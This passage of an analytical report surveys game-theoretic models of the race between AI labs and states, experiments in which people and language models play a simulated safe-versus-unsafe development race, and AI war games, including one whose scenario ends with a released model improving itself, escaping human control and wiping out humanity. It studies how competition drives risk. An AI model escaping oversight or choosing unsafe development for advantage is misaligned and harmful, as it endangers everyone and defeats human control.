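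The two causes also have different implications for the dispute about capitalism. If labs in a market agreed to share the prize equally regardless of which finished first, the contest between them would end, but each would still neglect the danger to the others. Rival state laboratories would neglect that danger too.

Gan took the 75% input from the AI Futures Project and treats it as the upper end of a range. The lower end is 25%, which another forecasting group, Samotsvety, gave in 2022 as the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%.

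When Gan assumes a starting risk of 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The contest explains 69% of those 21 points if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the starting risk is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs spend more than half their computing power on capability research, which is enough to explain the assumed pace without a contest.

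The common rule's 69-month timeline also requires patient investors. At one doubling every six months, computing power would grow nearly 3,000-fold in that time, while the labs used less than 0.1% of it to make their models more capable. Gan's model assumes this growth continues whatever the labs do. But companies that had almost stopped improving their products might struggle to pay for it, and slower growth would change the 69-month figure.

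The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's. Counting the people outside the industry who could die in a catastrophe would favour more caution, though the benefits of better AI to customers could favour more speed.

### What happens if every lab publishes at once

One of Gan's results is more favourable to openness than the 2013 model was. If every lab immediately published each discovery about AI capabilities, all of them would always have the same technology, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

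Sharing research would also remove the hazard externality. With private research, a lab gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger. With shared research, one lab's work brings arrival forward for all three, but only by a third as much as if all three had done the same work. The lab's benefit from earlier arrival therefore shrinks in the same proportion as the danger it adds, so it weighs the two exactly as a common rule would. Capability research would fall to an average of 0.06% of computing power, compared with 0.33% if the contest were removed but research stayed private.

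Current open-source AI falls far short of this. A company that publishes a model several months after building it keeps a head start for those months, and it may never publish its methods. Labs that kept some research private would have a reason to race again. Published discoveries would also reach foreign developers, which Gan's model leaves out. The model covers only loss of control over AI, not the risk that terrorists or criminals would use what the labs had published.

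Publishing safety research, or disclosing how much computing power a lab devotes to it, would not slow the race, because the race slows only if capability discoveries stop giving their owner an advantage.

### One careful lab and two that keep racing

A single lab that adopts the common rule's pace lowers the risk much less than all three labs would together. In Gan's baseline, its two rivals cut their research shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from all three adopting the rule. If the single lab cuts its share to 10% instead, its rivals cut theirs to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%. Limiting every lab to 10% would lower it to 52%.

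When one lab slows down, its rivals do not always follow. Its restraint improves their chances of winning, which can make further speed more or less attractive to them. When *N* labs are moving at nearly equal speeds, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a company's value without it. With three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small act of restraint gets no response. With four labs the threshold is 8, and the same prize would make the others speed up slightly. The prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that competitors will follow a careful firm therefore depends heavily on market conditions, such as the number of labs and the value of the prize.

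A voluntary agreement on speed would be fragile for a related reason. If all three labs were following the common rule, a lab that arrived a month early would gain 2.75% through the prize and earlier arrival, and lose less than 0.1% from the hazard it added. Each lab would have a strong incentive to cheat, especially if it could do so secretly.

### Why audits do not slow the race

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because a lab that went a month faster would still gain the same 2.75%. Making the audits compulsory would not change this if the law still let each lab choose its own pace.

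Audits could still make the race safer if they led labs to do more safety research. When Gan raises the safety share from 5% to 25% of every lab's computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the maximum possible with that safety share. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

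In Gan's model, labs speed up when development becomes safer, because each month of haste is then less dangerous. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

Gan does not model the details of the audits, such as how often an auditor would find a serious fault or what would happen next. An auditor who could hold back a new model until the lab fixed it would affect speed directly, because the lab could then lose its lead through poor safety work.

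An agreement among firms to limit the pace of research would raise problems under competition law. American courts already judge some joint research and standard-setting case by case, and Gan suggests treating such an agreement differently from one on prices or output. But the model does not show that an exemption would be harmless. The accord has a milder version of the same problem. Its signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in October 2026 that this may raise antitrust concerns.

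## When rivals slow down out of self-interest, 2025 to 2026

An agreement on speed would be easier to keep if each lab preferred to slow down whenever its rivals did. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, one of several recent papers on when competitors would hold back without a government forcing them to.

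The papers reach conflicting conclusions. In one, the prospect of even an enormous shared catastrophe does not slow the race. In another, pausing is in a competitor's own interest if the catastrophe would be large enough. The conclusions differ mostly because the papers assume different things about what a competitor achieves by holding back alone.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed outpaces it. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face a hazard that could permanently end their profits.

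Developing at full speed increases a firm's profits at a rate *α* and reduces its rival's at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when both race. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about everyone else's losses.

A firm following the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where both firms are. Firms that are level race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, while the leader may press on for a while before waiting.

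### Why both firms may prefer to pace

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, and the firms start level and exactly on the threshold. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, and the hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm may not survive to collect them. Each dollar of current annual profit is therefore worth:

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

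If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no hazard:

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when:

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. Pacing is the better choice when the hazard costs more than that.

For example, if *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and *r* is 30%, and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoff is a hazard of 5% a year. The values of *α*, *β* and *r* are a tenth of those in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, so that a period can stand for a year.

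| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $4.35 | $4.00 | Racing |
| 7% | $3.70 | $4.00 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | $3.13 | $4.00 | Pacing |

At 3%, no understanding between the firms could keep them on the threshold. A firm at full speed can never fall behind, so it is guaranteed at least $4.35.

At 7%, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still race. Suppose one of two evenly matched firms is certain that the other will race forever. Slowing down would not make it safer, because its rival's AI would be above the threshold anyway. It would get $3.70 by racing, $2.70 by moving at the speed of safety research and $2.13 by stopping, so it races. Pacing works only if each firm expects the other to match its restraint, so this is another trust dilemma.

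Racing stops being an equilibrium at a second, higher cutoff of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 10% in the example. When a firm with a small lead is on the threshold and the follower is below it, the leader alone decides whether there is any danger, at least until the follower catches up. Slowing to the speed of safety research removes the hazard but halves the 20% growth the leader gets from its own work, a loss of 10 percentage points a year. The follower's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so with a hazard above 10%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the follower never will. Fudenberg and Koh show that always racing fails as a strategy above this cutoff and that pacing succeeds, but they do not rule out every other dangerous equilibrium.

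Faster safety research makes restraint more likely in this model. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%, so at a 7% hazard, pacing is the only one of the two strategies that works. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to better safety research by speeding up. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can grow without risk by keeping to the threshold, and they can grow faster when the threshold moves faster.

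Restraint also has to start early. AI that is already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so a long pause brings both slow growth and continued risk. With a 7% hazard, evenly matched firms would pause only if safety research could catch up within about eight months. If catching up took longer, they would race, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. A firm that is very pessimistic about safety research may therefore be harder to restrain than one that expects a solution soon.

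*Racing to Ruin* contains a similar result. If past development leaves a permanent background risk, that risk discourages firms from developing further only if doing so would increase it. A fixed risk cannot stop them, however severe it is, and a higher one makes them race for longer because they have less of a future to protect.

### What hidden models do to an agreement

In the analysis so far, each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. To account for labs' unreleased internal models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, *L*, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

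A firm that secretly races can now build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. If the delay *L* is six months and *g* is 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed work. The rival can race in response, but it can't close the gap, so the threat of retaliation is weaker.

In the example, pacing can survive the following delays:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
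|---|---|
| 3% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10½ months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

The two-year limit depends on how fast the industry moves. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, as in Fudenberg and Koh's original numbers, the limit would be about ten weeks. In this version, both firms racing also remains an equilibrium whatever the delay or hazard, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless gains nothing by slowing down alone.

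Companies could therefore benefit from revealing their progress before releasing anything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, track a company's internal work. In the 2013 race model, knowing more about rivals often made teams more reckless, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use this knowledge to reward restraint and punish cheating.

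### The suicide region

The economist David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. His paper first appeared in December 2025, and a later draft is Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states compete to deploy AGI. It works as intended with probability *π* and is then worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The first to deploy pays *I* to do so, and the follower receives a share *S* of the prize. The payoffs are:

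Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the state's choice between them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose a winner-take-all prize is worth 100, and deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of success. If it fails, each state loses 500 in the resulting catastrophe. The leader then expects to lose 30 and the follower 100. Each state would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling the loss from catastrophe to 1,000 changes the expected payoffs to −130 and −200, but leading is still better by 70.

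Two cutoffs define what Tan calls the suicide region. A state prefers leading to following when the prize is worth more than:

*I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is worth more than:

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*)

In the example, the two cutoffs are 12.5 and 137.5. Between them, states deploy AI even though they expect it to make them worse off. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, the second cutoff rises to 262.5 and the first stays the same, so a worse catastrophe widens this range. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

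They could do that by sharing the prize or by making a developer post a deposit that it would lose if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. For deployment to match the two states' joint interest in the example, the follower would need about 48% of the prize, or the deposit would have to be 1,000, ten times the value of the prize. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover human extinction.

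The cancellation effect depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. The game changes if both can wait. In the table below, waiting together is worth 0, and if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −100 |
| **State deploys** | −30 | −65 |

A state's best reply is still to deploy if its rival deploys, but to wait if its rival waits. When the state is unsure what its rival will do, its best choice depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If the loss from a catastrophe is 500, the state should wait when it is more than 54% sure that its rival will. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 21%.

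Tan anticipates part of this objection, saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default. That may fairly describe some moments in the competition between the United States and China, but this claim about how the two governments behave does not follow from the fact that they share the danger.

### A moratorium between selfish states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues make the opposite case in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), arguing that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban.

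Each state in their model either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a pausing state wins, there is no danger, but pausing lowers a state's chance of winning. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe at −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

For two equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when:

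*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1

It is the best reply even to a rival that races when:

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1

Here *s* is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, e is about 2.718, and *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*. When *σ* is larger, luck matters more and the boost is smaller. If the states are unequal, each has its own pair of cutoffs, found by replacing the ½ in each formula with the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

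The table gives the results for four races. A *C* of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

| Race | Both states can pause if *C* is above | Both states are certain to pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Level, winner takes all, little luck (*σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more luck (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Little luck, but the loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
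| Winner takes all, little luck, one state has an 88% chance if both make the same choice | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the four possible situations Preemption, Trust, Safe Harmony and Subversion. In the first race, both states race when *C* is below 1.6 (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9 they might race or pause, depending on what each expects of the other (Trust), and above 8.9 both pause (Safe Harmony). In Subversion, which happens only when the states are unequal, the front-runner pauses but the weaker state keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. This happens in the last race when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6.

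These cutoffs are low for anyone who thinks of the catastrophe as extinction, but they depend on an unusual meaning of "pause". In the first race, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and building it safely, so its restraint lowers the risk for everyone. If pausing meant stopping completely, the rival would be certain to win, and the danger would be the same whether or not the first state raced. Racing would then be the best reply to a racing rival however large *C* was, which is Tan's cancellation effect. A real moratorium would be closer to a complete stop, so it would rely more on trust than the last column suggests.

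Roussel and colleagues think that the scope for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls like this measure the public's worry, which may differ from the value that the few officials who would make the decision assign to *C*. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

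### When one side thinks the risk is small

In all the models that produce restraint, both sides must believe in the danger, but experts disagree about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise very capable AI, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about safety may change people's minds, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it.

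The leaders of the main Western labs say they take the risk seriously. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk both put it at 10% or more, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis "definitely non-zero". The essay also quotes an opponent, Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. In the essay's model, the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks doom would be no worse than winning would be good. One reader pointed out that some leaders might come close to that view if they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about whether to stop.

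Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that both firms know the hazard. Suppose instead that, in the earlier example, one firm puts it at 7% a year and the other at 2%. The sceptic values racing at $4.55 and pacing at $4.00, so it races whatever its rival promises. The worried firm, which is level with it, then races too, as the more worried government did in RAND's model. It would do so even if it put the hazard at 50%, because stopping would not bring the sceptic's AI back below the safety threshold. If the hazard really is 7%, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 50%, whereas it would have been zero if both firms had believed that figure and paced.

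The worried firm has more influence if it is ahead, because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the sceptic catches up. At the speeds in the example, a lead worth six months of full-speed work would provide a year of safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) illustrates how much less this achieves than a joint pause, using a scenario in which the most dangerous stretch of AI progress lasts 18 months at full speed and the follower is six months behind. A leader that pauses alone and works on safety has at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 29% at best. If both sides pause for 24 months, the chance is 6.7%.

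Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas lead to a similar result. In the first race in the table, suppose one state sets *C* at 5 and the other sets it at 1. The first state would pause if its rival also set *C* at 5, but against this rival it races, and the risk is 15%. If the first state set *C* at 12, it would pause anyway, but its rival would then win 82% of the time, so the risk would fall only to about 12%.

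Rivals do not need to agree on the exact size of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms that estimate it at 6% and 9% would both prefer to pace, so evidence that raised a sceptic's estimate from 2% to 6% would be enough to make an agreement possible.

Disagreement about who is more careful can be just as harmful. Tan considers a state that thinks its own AI has a better chance of being safe than its rival's. Leading then has an extra attraction, which he calls the saviour premium:

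*D*(*π*self − *π*rival)

If a state puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium is 50 when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, and 100 when it would mean a loss of 1,000. In this case, a state that fears catastrophe more will race harder. Both states can believe they are more likely to succeed than the other, although they can't both be right. Tan sees the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has justified building advanced AI partly by the dangers of leaving it to others.

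### Doubts about whether a rival would stop

Two firms that believe in the danger may still race if neither knows what the other believes. A firm's statements are weak evidence of what it believes, because a firm that doubts the danger also gains if its rival slows down, and so has a reason to sound worried.

*Racing to Ruin* examines firms' doubts about whether their rivals will stop. In its model, stopping is permanent and only further development creates danger. If two rational firms can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that the other will stop as soon as it does. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A rival that did not believe in the danger would look much the same to other firms.

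In one example, a firm takes two periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop together or race forever. Above 17%, firms willing to stop become increasingly likely to do so. If each gives the other a 50% chance of being willing, two willing firms have at most a 4% chance of racing forever. The firms need this little trust because racing in the example carries a 63% chance of disaster in a single period, and they would need more if the danger were smaller.

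Faster detection does not always help. Suppose trust is low, at about 8%. If news that a rival has stopped takes three periods to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop on a set date. If the delay is one period, that agreement fails, because each firm would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. If the delay is half a period, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow quickly. Inspections that are fast enough to tempt each side to wait for proof, but too slow to reward the side that stops first, could therefore leave two distrustful rivals worse off.

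## Experiments and war games with simulated AI races, 2020 to 2026

The race models show what competitors would do if they worked out their best choices and cared only about the payoffs in the equations. Real people may do neither, so researchers have put volunteers, language models and policy specialists into simulated AI races to see how they behave.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. They adapted the game from the 2019 model by Han and colleagues. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a little experimental money, with the player's own earnings listed first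 here:

| | Competitor safe | Competitor unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which made the expected length nine rounds. Whoever had taken the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

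A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race kept their earnings.

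The next table shows what a player could expect to earn in total if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, as in a trust dilemma. But players can change their choice between rounds, and a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who never makes one. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to 99. Two careful players therefore have good reason to distrust each other even in the most dangerous version.

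### What the players did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. In the rounds after the first, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han publicly registered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. Researchers register predictions so that they cannot pick a hypothesis to fit their results. The prediction failed because there was no clear difference between the two versions.

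Domingos and Han added the 10% version later. Players were less careful in it, but the versions ran on different dates and attracted different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. After Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality, other personal characteristics and paired players' influence on each other, the 10% version no longer differed clearly from the others.

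The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it in the previous round as after a safe move. A player with a 50% chance of choosing it after a safe move would therefore have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In their preregistered analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the link was weaker and could more easily have been due to chance.

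The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is more fragile. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development next. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. Among players whose own last move had been unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again.

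One difficulty is that unsafe moves put players in the lead, so habitually reckless players are often ahead. The rules also encourage trailing players to gamble, because they earn more in each round by choosing unsafe development and cannot suffer a setback until they catch up. A real lab in second place could still cause a catastrophe, and would suffer from it too.

Players who began with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later, although this link weakened once the analysis included the rival's moves and the state of the race. Before the race, each player had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a large but uncertain one. Those who picked riskier gambles were not clearly more likely to choose unsafe development. This fits the view that a race can make ordinary people reckless, but one choice among gambles is a rough measure of a person's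 general appetite for risk.

The experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful, because every player competed with a rival for the same prize. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, so someone working alone might have chosen it too. To test the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare these players with others who had no rival, or who shared the prize however the race ended.

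The stakes were also much lower than in AI development. A setback cost a player a few pounds at most and hurt nobody else, so it was more like a failed product than an extinction. Executives have far more to lose, but they also have months to think and lawyers to advise them. These differences might make them more careful than the volunteers, or more determined to win.

### Language models in the same race

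In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against copies of itself.

A model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so the researchers first tested comprehension. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly and made no mistakes when looking up the earnings from a single round. But it was right only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race after a move, and 17% of the time when calculating an expected payoff.

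Changes in wording also affected the Qwen model's play. The researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the model different background stories about the race. Changing the story shifted the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe but made no difference when Q did, although the choice of letter should not matter to a player who understands the game.

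The seven models in the main comparison did not take the comprehension test. They are newer than the Qwen model and may well understand the game better, but their moves alone do not show that.

The models differed greatly in how often they chose unsafe development:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
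| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but the two OpenAI models did not. Of the two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. In the table of expected earnings, this is also the more profitable policy for two players who always make the same choice.

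GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted everyone's opening moves into 11 common patterns, the human players used all 11, while the Claude Opus 5 players used only two. A simulation that filled an industry with copies of one model would miss most of this variety.

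A sentence describing the company's executive as cautious or fond of risk could change the results sharply. In the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A researcher could therefore make the same model look prudent or reckless by choosing its instructions, and so could a company that let AI agents make its decisions.

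### Why adding players had no single effect

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased, and each figure came from only 30 races.

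Adding a player also changed the game in other ways. The players divided a fixed amount of income in each round, so every newcomer made the others poorer:

| Players | Earnings per round if all are safe | Earnings per round if all are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

With five players, a group that always played safe would lose money in every round before anyone won the prize. The instructions also became longer with more opponents, which matters for models that are sensitive to wording. These races therefore cannot settle economists' disagreement over whether five competing labs would be more dangerous than two.

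The effect of being behind depended on the model and its instructions. When the instructions did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With the boldest descriptions, it acted unsafely more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%), perhaps because the players in front were those that had taken more risks. GPT-5.4-nano's play changed with the description but varied little with position.

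### War games with policy specialists

An experiment in which players choose between two buttons leaves out most of what governments and companies can do. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop war game, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of the game after it had been played at 30 events. The game's designers wanted to explore plausible futures, but also to educate people working on AI policy and raise awareness.

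Between 2020 and 2024, the organisers ran 43 games of a later version. With help from a specialist in gathering expert judgement, they then questioned the three senior facilitators to draw lessons from the games. The facilitators described races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these were not always robust.

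The facilitators' recollections are much weaker evidence of how often races or cooperation occur than a record of every game, scored by people who had not taken part, would be. The facilitators had helped to run the games and may have remembered dramatic endings more easily than dull ones. All 43 games also came from a single project, so they are not independent tests of how states behave.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a later game in Paris. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. When human-level AI came within reach, no team spent any of its resources that turn on safety research. The moderator warned that catastrophe was now only a matter of time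 and urged the teams to cooperate, but they kept racing. In the game's version of 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

The players' decisions are more informative than the ending. Twelve people who knew the subject neglected safety research because they distrusted one another, even though the moderator had told them where this would lead. But the organisers decided the consequences of that neglect. According to TIME, their view that advanced AI is coming soon and is very likely to be dangerous is "baked into the game's rules". If safety research had required few resources under the rules, or accidents had been easy to survive, the same decisions could have ended well.

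The players in Paris didn't have to answer to voters or shareholders, and nobody would die if a team lost control of its AI. Players may take risks in a game because a crisis is more interesting than a long negotiation. People who choose to spend a day on an AI war game may also have stronger views about the technology than the officials who would make the real decisions. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things could go wrong, which a game can give them even if it isn't an accurate forecast.

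Serving officials have played out similar scenarios. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a planning process in which officials played possible American and Chinese moves against each other. The process involved the departments of defence, state, energy and commerce, with meetings in the White House Situation Room. These participants were much closer to the people who would make such decisions, but the details are classified and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

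*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises on advanced AI that RAND has run. Participants respond to an acute crisis for American security or the economy, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. Because the designers choose the crisis, such an exercise can show that a government has no plan for it, but not how likely it is.

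## What companies and governments did as the race intensified, 2023 to December 2026

A frontier lab that delays a model may lose customers and investors, whereas players in a war game lose no real money by being careful. Since 2023 the labs have made public safety promises, and keeping those promises has sometimes meant delaying a release. How the labs behaved in those cases is evidence of how competition affects safety.

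The race models imply that labs will keep their promises while doing so is easy, then drop or reinterpret them when keeping them would slow the labs down. People who think competition improves safety, by contrast, expect labs to spend more on safety and hold back more often as AI becomes more dangerous, because customers, courts and regulators would punish a disaster.

Some conduct fits both predictions. A lab that asks for industry-wide rules may care about safety, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts the same request from a lab that is racing and wishes it could stop. Conduct is better evidence of which prediction is right when a lab gives something up and its rivals do not.

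### The first promises, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading lab stopped. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he thinks using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If the labs had little to learn from a pause, their failure to pause is weaker evidence that competition prevented one.

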